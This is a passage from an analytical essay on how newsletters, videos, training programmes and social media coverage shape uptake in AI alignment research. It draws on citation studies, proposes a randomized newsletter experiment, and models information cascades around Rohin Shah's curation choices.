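Readers valued the summaries more than the newsletter's help in finding things to read. They also valued the opinions less than the regular summaries, although Shah had thought in 2019 that the opinions were probably the key feature. By far the most common comment was that the newsletter helped people keep up with the field, especially with work that was not on the Alignment Forum. But fewer than 3% of subscribers answered, and those who had stopped reading had little reason to respond.

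Readers can also enjoy a summary without understanding it. In 2019, when Shah wondered why so many people outside the field subscribed to such a technical newsletter, one hypothesis was that summaries gave them an "illusion of understanding". Shah did not find this plausible and thought it more likely that the newsletter was easier to follow than it seemed to its author. Neither the ratings nor the click figures can settle this, since a confused reader and a well-informed one could both give a 5 without clicking any links.

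### Robert Miles and the other video makers

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to estimate which AI safety video channels gave the best value for money. They multiplied the minutes people spent watching each channel by three quality scores, then divided by the channel's costs. The scores covered how important the audience was, how well the message got across, and how much the evaluator agreed with it. For good channels, the result was between 150 and 300 adjusted minutes per dollar.

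While preparing the estimates, Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety creators they watched or liked. Essentially everyone named Robert Miles first, even though other channels had more views. Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos, though the published analysis more cautiously describes the videos as at least part of the reason. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a score of 12 based on these answers. Rational Animations, an animation channel with more views, got 4.

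The poll was very informal. Abramovitch messaged four people who worked in AI safety and put the question to about 46 others at Mox, a San Francisco venue, and at a social event called Taco Tuesday. Nobody recorded how many of the 46 worked in the field, so the count of three can't be converted into a share of researchers. The video maker Michaël Trazzi pointed out that Miles was the first AI safety YouTuber and one of the few who appear on screen, so his name would be the first to come to mind. The result still agrees with Filan's survey, in which both newcomers and paid researchers rated Miles 3.4 as a recommendation for newcomers. Miles's videos are the best-supported example of secondary media bringing people into alignment.

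Trazzi, one of the creators ranked, also disputed the data. Abramovitch and Chen had underestimated the viewing time for his TikTok clips by a factor of about ten. For another podcast, they had used roughly 17 million views from its owner's whole channel, although the podcast itself had about one million. Miles calculated that the study had understated the cost-effectiveness of his work by a factor of at least 12. Part of that disagreement was about method, because the study had counted the value of his unpaid time as a cost and left out his videos for the channel Computerphile. Abramovitch defended the estimates as a first attempt and invited corrections, but errors this large make the ranking of channels of little use.

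Even accurate viewing figures would not measure how videos change what people do. Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, argued that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. A video by the channel Siliconversations, devoted entirely to persuading viewers to email their representatives, led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. Trazzi believed that a Rational Animations video with about 18 times as many views had led to far fewer. The comparison shows that viewing time and behaviour can be only loosely connected, but sending an email takes seconds, so it is weak evidence about what makes someone take up research.

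Trazzi also described learning about *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, first by hearing two of its authors interviewed on a podcast, then by reading the full text while listening to the narration, and later by watching two videos about it. Each version added something, but Trazzi still felt unsure of much of the background research. The podcast led Trazzi to the primary source, while some newsletter readers seem to have stopped at the summary. However, Trazzi is hardly a typical listener, since making videos about AI safety is Trazzi's job.

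One of those two videos came from 80,000 Hours, which had expected its first long video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million. In a retrospective, 80,000 Hours (2025) wrote that it had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed viewers' behaviour. It guessed that an hour of video was worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour on its website. That range is too wide to tell whether the video has brought more people into alignment research than Miles's much smaller channel.

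### What the training programmes know about their entrants

Training programmes can find out more easily, since they can question people who did enter the field. But none of the surveys and reports from MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact and 80,000 Hours distinguishes how alignment researchers first encountered the field from what influenced them later.

The 2024 EA Survey, which covers the wider effective altruism movement, shows why it matters to distinguish how people first heard of the movement from what got them involved. About 16% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, and 18% from someone they knew. When asked what had been important in getting them involved, 59% named 80,000 Hours, according to its own review of its work (80,000 Hours, 2025), and 45% named personal contacts. Both percentages rose partly because respondents could give only one answer to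 the first question but several to the second. The order also changed, so a survey that asked only about first contact would have ranked personal contacts ahead of 80,000 Hours.

The figures for 80,000 Hours partly reflect who answered the survey. Almost a fifth of respondents had reached it through 80,000 Hours, and without them the figures fall to 11.5% and 53%. Effective altruism also covers global poverty and animal welfare, so these numbers can't be taken as a description of alignment researchers.

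80,000 Hours has a large audience. People spent about 375,000 hours on its podcast in 2024, and its newsletter had more than 560,000 subscribers at the end of that year. It spent $4.8 million on advertising and sponsorship over two and a half years, then cut back after concluding that the ads were not attracting its most promising users cheaply enough. This suggests that reaching many people does not necessarily mean reaching future researchers.

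MATS (2026) analysed 123 responses to a survey of its former fellows, conducted in the third quarter of 2025. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. These answers fit the view that mentors and colleagues shape careers, but the question was only about the programme's effects. Successful alumni were more likely to reply, and the analysis does not cover how respondents found alignment or what they read before applying.

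About 370 people applied to ARENA, a London programme that teaches technical skills for safety work, and 29 took part in early 2026. ARENA wanted people who already knew something about the field, so it advertised on the 80,000 Hours job board, in AI safety chat groups and on its own mailing list. Participants had therefore met the ideas elsewhere, but ARENA doesn't say where in its report. Once they arrive, they work closely with primary sources. During one week, they reproduce results from important interpretability papers. ARENA has since added exercises on emergent misalignment, so someone who first heard of that finding in a newsletter could test it in code.

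Courses like these are now commonly recommended. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey of people running safety organizations, in which several training programmes came up repeatedly as the best way to gain skills. One commenter on the forum post *Why not just send people to Bluedot* thought BlueDot Impact's curriculum had become the default introductory reading, and the post's author also sent people to it. 80,000 Hours tells people who want to enter the field that the foundations take a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening. These sources don't show how many people finish the reading, or whether they do it before or after hearing the same ideas on a podcast.

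Even recent entrants may struggle to say how they arrived. *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?* (Jones, 2024) describes a follow-up with 125 people who had applied to BlueDot Impact courses in the previous three months and gave only "LinkedIn" as their source. Of the 51 who replied, 26 had seen somebody's post, 15 had seen an advertisement or a post from the course's own account, six came another way, and four could not remember. Since applicants can be this vague within three months of applying, researchers' accounts of which podcast mattered to them five years ago deserve some caution.

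A few people have tried to ask directly what shaped people's views on AI safety. *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety* announced a survey, expected to get about 100 responses, that would compare people's first exposure to AI safety with the arguments they now found convincing. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, another group offered to share, only privately, a survey that asked 70 people roughly what had converted them.

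In another attempt, a forum user questioned three people with backgrounds in machine learning. The user reported that all three had first heard about AI safety from 80,000 Hours or LessWrong, and that all three said *Superintelligence* had influenced them deeply. One person whom the user had contacted replied in the comments that they had not mentioned the book. Either the commenter was not one of the three, or the user's summary was wrong.

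## Whether coverage makes an idea spread

Papers that get news coverage or a lot of tweets also tend to get more citations, in fields from ornithology to urology. *Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research* (Peoples, Midway and colleagues, 2016) found this pattern across 1,599 ecology articles. *A case study exploring associations between popular media attention of scientific research* (Anderson, Odom and colleagues, 2020) found it in about 800 other articles, after trying to account for author and journal reputation.

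None of this shows that coverage causes citations. Suppose that 100 papers come out in a month. Twenty are excellent and will get 30 citations each, and the other 80 will get ten each, whether or not a newsletter covers them. An editor with good taste covers 15 of the excellent papers and five of the ordinary ones. The covered papers will average 25 citations and the rest about 11, even though coverage had no effect. Biologists call this explanation "good papers are good", a name that Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) credit to C. McClain in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*.

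Anderson and colleagues could not "confidently assert" a causal link or say whether media attention or scientific attention came first, according to Times Higher Education's *Research covered in mainstream media ‘gets more citations’*.

Coverage also depends on more than quality. *Media Stars* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,796 articles from three leading medical journals. By convention, medical researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Results just under that threshold got 60 to 110% more attention in news outlets, social media and policy documents than results just over it. A result at 4.9% is hardly better evidence than one at 5.1%, so quality is unlikely to explain the difference. But researchers may also prefer to cite significant results, so coverage and citations could rise together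 even if neither affected the other.

To isolate the effect of coverage, researchers need papers that were covered for reasons unrelated to their merits. Five studies have looked for such papers or tried to approximate them with statistical methods. None of the studies is about alignment, and only one is about machine learning.

### A newspaper strike and a numbered list

In 1978 a strike stopped sales of The New York Times for twelve weeks. The Times still printed a reduced edition for the record, so its reporters kept choosing medical papers to write about, but the public never saw the stories. David Phillips, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, realized that he could use this to test whether coverage itself increases citations. If the Times merely picked papers that would have been cited more anyway, the ones it picked during the strike should also have received extra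 citations.

Phillips and three colleagues published the results in 1991. They started with papers from the New England Journal of Medicine in 1979, when the Times was on sale as normal, and compared those the Times had covered with papers of the same type, in the same issue, that it had not. The covered papers had 72.8% more citations in the first year, according to Dunwoody in *Research on Reporting*, and stayed ahead for ten years. The gap remained when Phillips and colleagues reduced the influence of very high and very low counts, so a few heavily cited papers did not account for it. When they counted only citations in five leading journals, the gap grew to 92.7%. Papers that Times reporters chose during the strike got no more citations than the others.

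The study's main weakness is its small size. Twelve weeks is about a dozen issues of a weekly journal, and the Times would have picked only a few papers from them, so a real gap could easily go undetected. *How open science helps researchers succeed*, a review of the benefits of open publishing, describes the study as small and the evidence that news coverage raises citations as tentative. Editors may also have chosen papers for the reduced edition differently than they would have for a full newspaper.

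Even if the result is right, it concerns one of the most influential newspapers in the world. Phillips noted in a 1991 UCSD press release that many other outlets follow the Times in deciding what to cover, so the 72.8% may include the effect of their later stories as well.

Phillips thought that regular readers of the journal might see a finding twice, while other researchers might go to a paper they would otherwise have missed. Dunwoody puts more weight on status, arguing that scientists take coverage as a sign that a result is important, even in their own specialty. In one of Dunwoody's examples, the Times reported on a conference paper by the sociologist Laurel Richardson Walum. She then received more requests for information from other sociologists than from journalists, although she did not think the paper was her most important work. A newsletter might likewise tell a researcher that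 a paper exists, or persuade someone who already knew about it to take it seriously.

A weekly email to economists provided a cleaner test. Every Monday the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organization, sends a list of its new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. In 2013 and 2014 the average list had 20 papers. Staff checked each submission for things like funding disclosures, and a database then gave it the next available number, which determined its place in the email. The employee who compiled the list said that no author had ever asked about placement (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2015, *It's Good to be First*).

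Feenberg and colleagues compared papers from the same week, using an equation of this form:

ln(1 + y) = a + b × First + controls + week

Here y is a paper's number of views, downloads or citations, and First is 1 for the paper at the top of the list and 0 for the rest. The controls include the authors' track record, the subject and how long the paper waited for its number. The week term accounts for anything that affected the whole list that week, such as a holiday. The benefit of being first, b, was 0.33 for views, 0.29 for downloads and 0.27 for citations, which Feenberg and colleagues read as gains of about 33%, 29% and 27%.

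The order was not perfectly random, because papers that had waited longer tended to be nearer the top. If famous authors are slow to answer emails, the top paper might therefore be better than average. Feenberg and colleagues found no sign of this, as an author's past success did not predict a paper's position. They also compared the top paper only with others submitted on the same day, then only with the second paper on the list. Finally, they adjusted for views from people who had found the paper without using the email, a good measure of how interesting it was regardless of its position. The gains in views and downloads remained in all three checks.

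The citation result is much less certain. It was not significant in the two smaller comparisons, and the third check was not possible for citations. Only one paper a week can be first, so the main estimate depends on 104 papers, and its margin of error runs from a gain of about 1% to just over 50%. Papers lost about 1% of their views and downloads with each step down the list, but lower papers did not get fewer citations.

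Feenberg and colleagues think that subscribers skim, looking at the first few titles until something interrupts them. Being listed first raised a paper's views almost as much among readers with university email addresses (about 28%) as among all readers (34%). After seeing the results, the NBER began shuffling the order of the papers.

All of these papers were in the email, so the study measures the effect of prominence within a digest and doesn't show what happens to papers a digest leaves out. Still, it suggests that the order of items, which an editor might choose quickly, can affect which papers experts read.

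### Randomized tweets and encyclopedia articles

Branch and ten other biologists who had many Twitter followers ran their own experiment without telling those followers. Each biologist took one journal. About once a month, Branch drew five of the journal's new papers at random, and the biologist tweeted about one of them, also chosen at random. After ten rounds they had tweeted about 110 papers and left out 440. The random choice should have made the two groups about equally good, so any gap larger than chance would produce must have come from the tweets.

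The tweets briefly increased downloads. In the five journals with download data, tweeted papers had 3.9 times as many downloads as the others on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as many the next day. After that the difference faded. Three years later, the tweeted papers averaged 13.4 citations on Google Scholar and the others 12.0, a gain of 12%. On Web of Science, a more selective database, the averages were 8.6 and 8.0, a gain of 7%. If the tweets had no effect on citations, chance alone would still produce a gain at least as large as the one on Google Scholar about one time in six, and at least as large as the one on Web of Science about one time in four.

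A single tweet is unlikely to do much more, since the average tweet led to 18 clicks on the link. If the Google Scholar gain were real and came entirely from those clicks, every 13 clicks would have produced an extra citation.

Branch and colleagues' data do not justify their conclusion that the scientific literature seems "resilient to attention gaming on social media". Their Google Scholar figures imply a plausible range from about 11% fewer citations to 34% more, which includes the 27% increase that Feenberg and colleagues found for first place. Branch and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They duplicated their data until the gaps became significant, and estimated that they would have needed 330 tweeted papers for Google Scholar and 770 for Web of Science. Even these estimates are optimistic, because an average result would only just reach significance with that many papers. An experiment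 that large would still miss a real effect of the size they observed about half the time.

Medical journals have run similar trials. Branch and colleagues review four that measured citations. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* and *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* report on two more, the second of which is called #TweetTheJournal.

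| Trial | Promotion | Citations, promoted v. other papers | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health, 130 papers | The journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 4.11 v. 3.65 after two years | The Twitter account started with 403 followers |
| Cardiology, 694 papers | Tweets | 12% more | Promoted papers were also free to read for a day |
| Chest surgery, four papers a day | Tweets from 13 accounts | Rise of 3.1 v. 0.7 after one year | An outside reanalysis found no benefit, though the researchers stand by their result |
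| Headache, 48 papers | Press releases, graphics, and posts on many platforms | 11 to 19% more after two years | Significant in only two of three databases |
| Neurosurgery, 177 papers | One tweet from the journal | 5.35 v. 7.09 after two years | Downloads did not rise either |
| #TweetTheJournal, 162 papers | Posts on Twitter | Median of 1 v. 1 after one year | One year is short for medical citations |

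Every trial that found a clear gain has a flaw. In the cardiology trial, for example, the free access may have helped more than the tweets, and another reanalysis found the gain was not significant after allowing for how unevenly citations are spread. The headache trial had the broadest campaign and some of the better results, but only 24 papers in each group.

A good explanation can attract readers for years, whereas a tweet disappears from view within days. To test the effect of explanations, Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, paid chemistry PhD students $100 an article to write about graduate-level topics that Wikipedia lacked. The researchers uploaded about half of the 43 articles, chosen at random, in January 2015 and held back the rest. Of the five studies, this one tested the material most similar to an alignment explainer or a distilled forum post.

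Scientists rarely cite Wikipedia, even when they use it, so Thompson and Hanley looked for its influence in the wording of scientific papers. They turned each Wikipedia article and each paper from 50 leading chemistry journals into a list of word counts, giving more weight to rare words. They then scored how similar the lists were, from 0% for texts with no words in common to 100% for texts that use the same words in the same proportions. They scored papers from the six months before the upload and from a six-month period that began three months after it.

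Vocabulary drifts over time, so average similarity to the withheld articles fell by 0.077 percentage points between the two periods. Similarity to the uploaded articles rose by 0.041 points. The 0.118-point difference between these changes is the estimated effect of putting an article on Wikipedia. In simulations, changing about 0.12% of a paper's meaningful words, or one word in 830, produced a shift of this size. That is tiny for a single paper, but the estimate is an average over thousands of papers, most of which had little to do with the topic.

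Thompson and Hanley found the effect in introductions, results and conclusions, but did not detect it in methods sections. Chemists may have changed how they described their work without changing what they did in the laboratory. But most would have planned their experiments more than nine months before publication, too early for the new articles to influence them. Thompson and Hanley are therefore right not to treat the lack of a detected effect as evidence that Wikipedia has no influence on methods. The same timing makes the main result slightly surprising, since many of the papers must have been largely written before the upload.

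The analysis covers about 887,000 pairs of texts, but Thompson and Hanley randomized only 43 articles, so a few unusual topics could have strongly influenced the result. They tried again with 45 articles on econometrics, the statistics that economists use. Those pages had around 100 views a month each, compared with more than 4,400 for the chemistry pages, and the overall effect was not significant. Papers cited in the uploaded chemistry articles got about 21% more citations than papers cited in the withheld articles, but this could also have been chance. Thompson and Hanley call the citation result "causal evidence" in the abstract and "suggestive, but not conclusive" in the body of the paper.

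### Machine learning papers on Twitter

The largest gaps come from machine learning, the field closest to alignment. *Position* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the role of influencers in AI research, studied two Twitter accounts that post new machine learning papers to large audiences, one run by a user known as AK and the other by Aran Komatsuzaki. Nobody had randomized which papers they tweeted, so Weissburg and colleagues looked for a similar paper to compare with each one shared.

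1. They collected the papers that each account had linked to between December 2018 and October 2023, and looked up their details in Semantic Scholar, a research database.
2. For each conference or journal where a shared paper had appeared, they gathered the other papers from the same year.
3. They kept only candidates that matched the shared paper exactly on venue, year and open access. A candidate also had to fall in the same band for number of authors, and for the citation records of its first author and its most prominent one.
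4. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its topic. Then they paired the papers so that the total distance between topics was as small as possible.

This gave them matches for 6,890 of AK's papers and 955 of Komatsuzaki's. AK's papers had a median of 24 citations, and their matches had a median of 14. For Komatsuzaki's papers and their matches, the medians were 31 and 12.

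A famous author or a prestigious conference can't explain much of the gap if both papers in a pair have one. AK and Komatsuzaki also posted half of the papers within a day of release, so they can't have chosen those by citation count. But they could still recognize a fashionable topic, and the matching may not have controlled for that well. Weissburg and colleagues print a few random pairs. One is a close match, with both papers about whether language models' answers have real sources behind them. In another, the shared paper measures how much language models memorize, while its match is about expanding a training set by altering its examples. Interest in language models was growing rapidly at the time, so the memorization paper probably had a larger potential audience from the start.

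Weissburg and colleagues knew that shared papers might also be better in ways that the matching missed. To correct for this, they needed something that hidden quality would affect but a tweet would not, and they chose the scores that conference reviewers had given the papers. They labelled each paper as highly cited or not, depending on whether its citations were above a cutoff such as the median. Next they labelled each paper as highly scored or not in the same way. They then calculated:

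effect = (cited − scored, for shared papers) − (cited − scored, for matched papers)

In this formula, "cited" is the percentage of papers in the group that are highly cited, and "scored" is the percentage with high scores. Suppose 60% of the shared papers and 41% of their matches are highly cited, a gap of 19 percentage points. If 53% of the shared papers and 49% of the matches have high scores, the shared papers seem slightly better, by 4 points. Subtracting this from the citation gap leaves an effect of 15 points.

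Before the correction, the gap was 19 points with the cutoff at the median, 16 points for the most cited quarter and 9 points for the most cited tenth. The correction shrank all three gaps, but they remained significant.

The correction works only if the hidden differences affect review scores as much as they affect citations. That is plausible for technical quality but much less plausible for hype. A striking demonstration from a famous lab may attract tweets and citations while reviewers complain that the experiments are thin. The scores would then show no advantage, so the correction would subtract nothing, and the extra citations from the hype would count as an effect of the tweet. Weissburg and colleagues list hype among the hidden factors they want to remove, yet their examples of what review scores and citations have in common are quality, contribution and the authors' experience.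 They also could not adjust for the authors' institutions, because the data were too patchy.

The correction could also remove too much. The tweets often came before the conference had accepted a paper, so a reviewer might have seen one and scored the paper more generously. This is probably the smaller problem, because shared papers did not have significantly higher scores than their matches, though scores were available for only 939 of 7,222 pairs.

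Weissburg and colleagues say they can't determine without a randomized trial whether the accounts caused the extra citations. Their results are good evidence that the papers AK and Komatsuzaki share go on to get more citations, but weaker evidence that the tweets are the reason.

### Why the results differ

Studies that better rule out differences between the papers themselves tend to find smaller citation gaps. Weissburg and colleagues matched papers and found median citation counts 71% and 158% higher. The gap was 73% for the Times papers in 1979, 27% for the nearly random order of the NBER list, and 7 to 12% for Branch's random tweets. Much of the large gap in machine learning could therefore come from AK and Komatsuzaki choosing papers that would have done well anyway. But the studies also differ in who saw the coverage and when, so selection may not fully explain why the gaps vary.

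Only people who write papers can add citations. Branch and colleagues point out that Twitter accounts with more than 10,000 followers typically reach as many members of the public as scientists. AK and Komatsuzaki mostly post new papers, so their followers probably include a larger share of researchers. A safety newsletter is probably closer to these two accounts, with a small audience that includes many of the people who could use a result. Small outlets can matter outside research too. Harvard professor Gary King told the Harvard Gazette that even small and medium-sized news outlets can have a dramatic impact on national debate.

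Coverage should also help most when nobody can keep up with every new paper. On NBER lists of more than 20 papers, being listed first raised views by 39%, compared with 30% on shorter lists. The difference is within the margin of error, but it is what we would expect if readers were short of time. A polar biologist may see most of the new papers in the field's main journal without Twitter, but no machine learning researcher can do the same. Alignment has hundreds of new papers a week, so it is much more like machine learning.

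Timing may matter for a similar reason. In fast-moving fields, researchers can start building on a preprint within weeks, and those who hear about it first may cite it first. Others then find it in those papers' reference lists, so an early lead can grow. AK and Komatsuzaki shared 95% of their papers within a week. The biologists tweeted about papers up to about a month old, in fields where work takes longer. Branch and colleagues compared citations only after three years, so they would have missed a short head start that later faded. In Phillips's study, the gap was largest in the first year.

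Most of these studies are too small to show a strong conflict between their results. Feenberg and colleagues had 104 papers that were listed first, and Branch and colleagues had 110 that were tweeted. A true gain of 10 to 30% would fit both results. If effects in alignment are similar, a newsletter mention would noticeably help a paper but would not make an obscure one famous.

This is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the view that summaries only follow attention created elsewhere. Coverage can get people to open papers they would otherwise have skipped, even when the papers are chosen at random. But a weaker form of the view remains plausible, because most of the difference in citations between covered and uncovered papers could still come from the papers themselves. Citations are also an imperfect measure of uptake. A researcher can cite a paper in an introduction without changing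 what they work on, and Thompson and Hanley found no clear effect on methods.

### An experiment for a safety newsletter

An alignment newsletter could test whether coverage makes an idea spread by randomizing which papers it covers. If the editors normally cover ten papers a week, they could shortlist twenty that they would be happy to cover, sort them into ten pairs with similar topics and authors, and toss a coin for each pair. They would cover the winner and not mention the loser in the newsletter or on social media for a year. To reduce interference, they should leave out papers that are already famous and papers by their own colleagues.

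Before starting, the editors would publish a list of what they planned to measure, so that they could not pick the most flattering result. Downloads would show whether readers opened the papers. Citations after one and two years would show whether other researchers used them. The editors could count citations from other subfields separately, since Shah mainly hoped the Alignment Newsletter would reach those subfields. They could also ask researchers who wrote later papers what had led them to their projects, and search those papers for terms or methods that the covered papers had introduced.

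The experiment would have to be fairly large. The number of papers needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (2.8 × s ÷ d)²

where d is the effect to be detected and s is how much papers vary, both measured on the logarithm of citations. The factor of 2.8 gives the experiment four chances in five of detecting a real effect. In Feenberg and colleagues' data, s was about 1.3. For a gain of 28%, d is 0.25 and n is about 420. A newsletter that covered ten papers a week would reach that number in ten months, though it would then have to wait for the citations. For a gain of about 10%, n is more than 2,600, which would take five years. Several newsletters could share the work, and close pairing would reduce the numbers somewhat. But alignment papers may vary more than economics papers, and an editor who expects a small effect should probably rely more on downloads and surveys.

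Some editors will not want to hide good papers from their readers for a year. They could hold papers back for only three months, which would still show whether coverage affects early uptake. Or they could cover all the papers and randomize the order, as the NBER now does. Readers would miss nothing, but the experiment would measure only the effect of prominence.

Other newsletters and the forums would still cover some of the papers excluded by the coin toss. The experiment would therefore measure what one newsletter adds to everything else, and a small effect would not mean that secondary media as a whole have little influence. Measuring their combined effect would require several of the main outlets to agree to leave out the same papers.

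The editors should also track the papers they rejected before making the shortlist. In an ordinary week, an observer can see only that covered papers do better than uncovered ones. With the coin toss, the gap between papers that won the toss and papers that lost it would show how much of this difference comes from coverage. The gap between the losers and the rejected papers would show how much comes from the editors' ability to spot papers that would have done well anyway.

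## What curators choose and what they leave out

Few editors explain how they decide what to leave out. Shah explained how he decided for the Alignment Newsletter in 2019 and twice more in 2021, so it is the best documented case in the field. His rules changed considerably over that time, and subscribers who skipped these retrospectives may not have noticed.

### How Shah's choices changed

At a CHAI seminar, someone suggested that members take turns finding new papers for one another. Shah already kept a list for his own use, so he offered to do it alone. He circulated the newsletter inside the centre for almost two months before making it public, and by the fourth internal issue he was finding more than he could summarize.

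In the early days, only a few subfields seemed especially relevant to him, such as reward learning, where an AI system has to work out what people want. He tried to cover most of the good work in those. As he learned more, he became interested in many other subfields and could not keep up with them all. By 2021 he relied heavily on quick judgements about how exciting a paper would be, and many good, relevant papers never got a summary.

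Shah's own views also came to influence his selection more. When he started, his opinions about alignment changed every couple of months. By 2021 he had a fairly firm framework, and he wrote that he was choosing articles partly for how well they agreed with it, and so covering fewer. He expected other researchers would pick quite a different set. He warned that the newsletter was no longer as good for getting an overview of the field, which newcomers are the readers most likely to want. The narrower selection was not necessarily worse, since an editor who understands a field better can have good reason to leave out more of it.

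Software that Shah didn't control also narrowed what he saw. By 2019 Twitter was showing him more controversy and less research, and the tool he used to sort preprints had almost stopped working. He recruited six more writers that year, which might have kept the coverage broad, but by 2021 most of the team no longer wrote summaries. Shah thought the arrangement had worked well, but he chose not to replace them because the newsletter had become about his own views.

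In 2021 Shah also set out the tests he was using, which he described as his current practice rather than a policy he was committed to.

| Decision | Shah's test | What tended to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to summarize an article | It has a new idea, decent evidence that the idea is true, useful or worth considering, and some plausible use for an alignment researcher | Replications, and good work in subfields he could not follow |
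| Whether to highlight it | Most technical alignment researchers would find it useful to read | Important work for specialists |
| What to put in the summary | The authors would agree with it | Side claims that he thought were wrong |
| What to put in the opinion | He believes it, whether or not the authors do | Strong criticism |

The novelty test matters most for readers who rely on the newsletter to know what is true. Shah usually wouldn't cover a replication, though he could imagine doing so if he had doubts about the original result. A reader would therefore hear about a finding when it was new and least certain, and might never hear whether another team got the same result. No paper in Navaie's small sample cited an independent replication, which suggests that readers would not have learned this from the original papers either.

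Shah's treatment of mistakes had a similar effect. He normally left out claims he thought were wrong, unless they were central to the article. This saved readers from some errors, but it also made papers look more reliable than they were. He put strong criticism in a separate version that only his colleagues at CHAI received. He thought there was about a 90% chance that talking to a paper's authors would improve his opinion of it, so a harsh public review would often have been unfair. Still, readers outside CHAI could not assume that he approved of a paper because he hadn't criticized it.

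Shah found agent foundations hard to follow, and the gap in his coverage of it carried over into his spreadsheet of summaries. Someone searching the spreadsheet for a topic could easily mistake a gap in his coverage for a gap in the research. When a reader asked for yearly highlights, Shah suggested starting from someone else's annual literature review, because it might include an agent foundations paper he had not summarized.

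In 2021, Shah told readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. He wrote that doing so would be a mistake even for someone who deferred to him completely, because he often misjudged how important a paper was by his own standards. He also chose papers based on what other researchers would benefit from knowing, which is different from what would help the world. He gave the example of a paper with all the tricks needed to make learning from human feedback work in practice, which could be very valuable but which he probably wouldn't highlight, because many researchers don't train systems that way. A funder who counted appearances in the newsletter would undervalue this kind of work.

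### Could one newsletter mislead a whole field?

Shah thought the worst harm the newsletter could do was cause an information cascade. Its readers might all pick up the same belief from one issue, and each could then become overconfident because everyone else seemed to agree.

He was not very worried, for two main reasons. The newsletter covered so much that a single idea was unlikely to stick with everyone, so only big ideas he repeated often could be a problem. He also doubted that established researchers would adopt a big idea solely because others believed it, though they might give others' opinions too much weight. He cited his own unsuccessful arguments against the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm as evidence.

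*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that sensible people can all end up wrong even if none of them wants to conform. In one of its examples, a referee who knows that two other journals have rejected a paper has reason to reject it too, even after forming a good impression of it.

Suppose researchers decide one at a time whether a new method works. Each has private evidence, such as a quick test, that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier researchers decided, but not their evidence.

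1. The first researcher follows their own evidence.
2. The second can work out what the first one's evidence was. If the second researcher's evidence agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel out, and we can assume that the second researcher goes with their own.
3. If the first two made the same choice, the third sees two pieces of evidence on one side and has at most one on the other. They follow the first two whatever their own evidence says.
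4. The third researcher's choice therefore tells the fourth nothing new. The fourth is in the same position and also follows, as does everyone after them.

If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the third researcher is in the same position as the first. This happens 42% of the time. Otherwise the first two are both right (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both wrong (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). A cascade starts sooner or later, and the chance that it is wrong is

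0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.16, or 16%.

This version, in which an undecided person trusts their own evidence, comes from Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?* In the 1992 model, an undecided person tosses a coin instead. With evidence that is right a fraction p of the time, the chance of ending in a correct cascade is then

p(p + 1) ÷ 2(1 − p + p²).

For p = 0.7 this is about 75%, so the cascade is wrong 25% of the time. The coin makes things worse because the second researcher sometimes copies the first against their own evidence, and the third then treats one piece of evidence as probably two. Someone working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching a long line of colleagues barely helps.

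A widely read digest is closer to a special case in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021). If everyone believes that the first person is even slightly better informed than the rest, the second person defers to them immediately, and so does everyone after that. The whole group then depends on one person's evidence. The table gives the chance that most of a group of 15 is wrong when each person's own evidence is right 70% of the time.

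| How the 15 people decide | Chance that most are wrong |
|---|---|
| All use their own evidence | 5% |
| Five copy a digest that is right 70% of the time, and ten use their own evidence | 19% |
| All copy a digest that is right 70% of the time | 30% |
| All copy a digest that is right 90% of the time | 10% |

If five people in a group of 15 copy the same digest and the other ten think for themselves, the group does worse than if all 15 had made up their own minds, unless the digest is right at least 95% of the time. When the digest is wrong, all five copiers make the same mistake at once. Copying can still help the individual, since a reader whose own evidence is right 70% of the time does better by following a digest that is right 90% of the time.

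The model leaves out several things that make cascades less likely in alignment research than these numbers suggest. Curators may be much better informed than their readers, as Shah probably was on many subjects. Readers can check a paper or try the method, and research keeps producing new evidence. Readers can also hold a belief with 60% confidence, whereas people in the model have to say yes or no. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in the survey that when people can adjust their actions by small amounts, others can usually still learn from them, and cascades do not form. This is more reassuring about beliefs than about careers, since joining a project is usually a yes-or-no decision.

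The most important difference is that a digest can pass on evidence as well as conclusions. In the same survey, people who can see one another's evidence eventually settle on the right answer. When Shah explained how an experiment worked, readers got some of the evidence and could judge it for themselves, whereas his opinion alone was more like the choices in the model. His move towards longer explanations should therefore have made a cascade less likely.

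Wrong cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on so little evidence. Peres and colleagues studied what happens if some people ignore everyone else and go by their own evidence. A long line needs very few such people. By their formula, if each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, the thousandth person should ignore the others with a probability of only about 2.4%. That would be enough for the chance of error to keep falling towards zero, even if nobody knew who the independent people were. In alignment, someone who reruns an experiment regardless of what newsletter writers thought of it plays this role. But because of the novelty test, Shah would usually not have covered the result.

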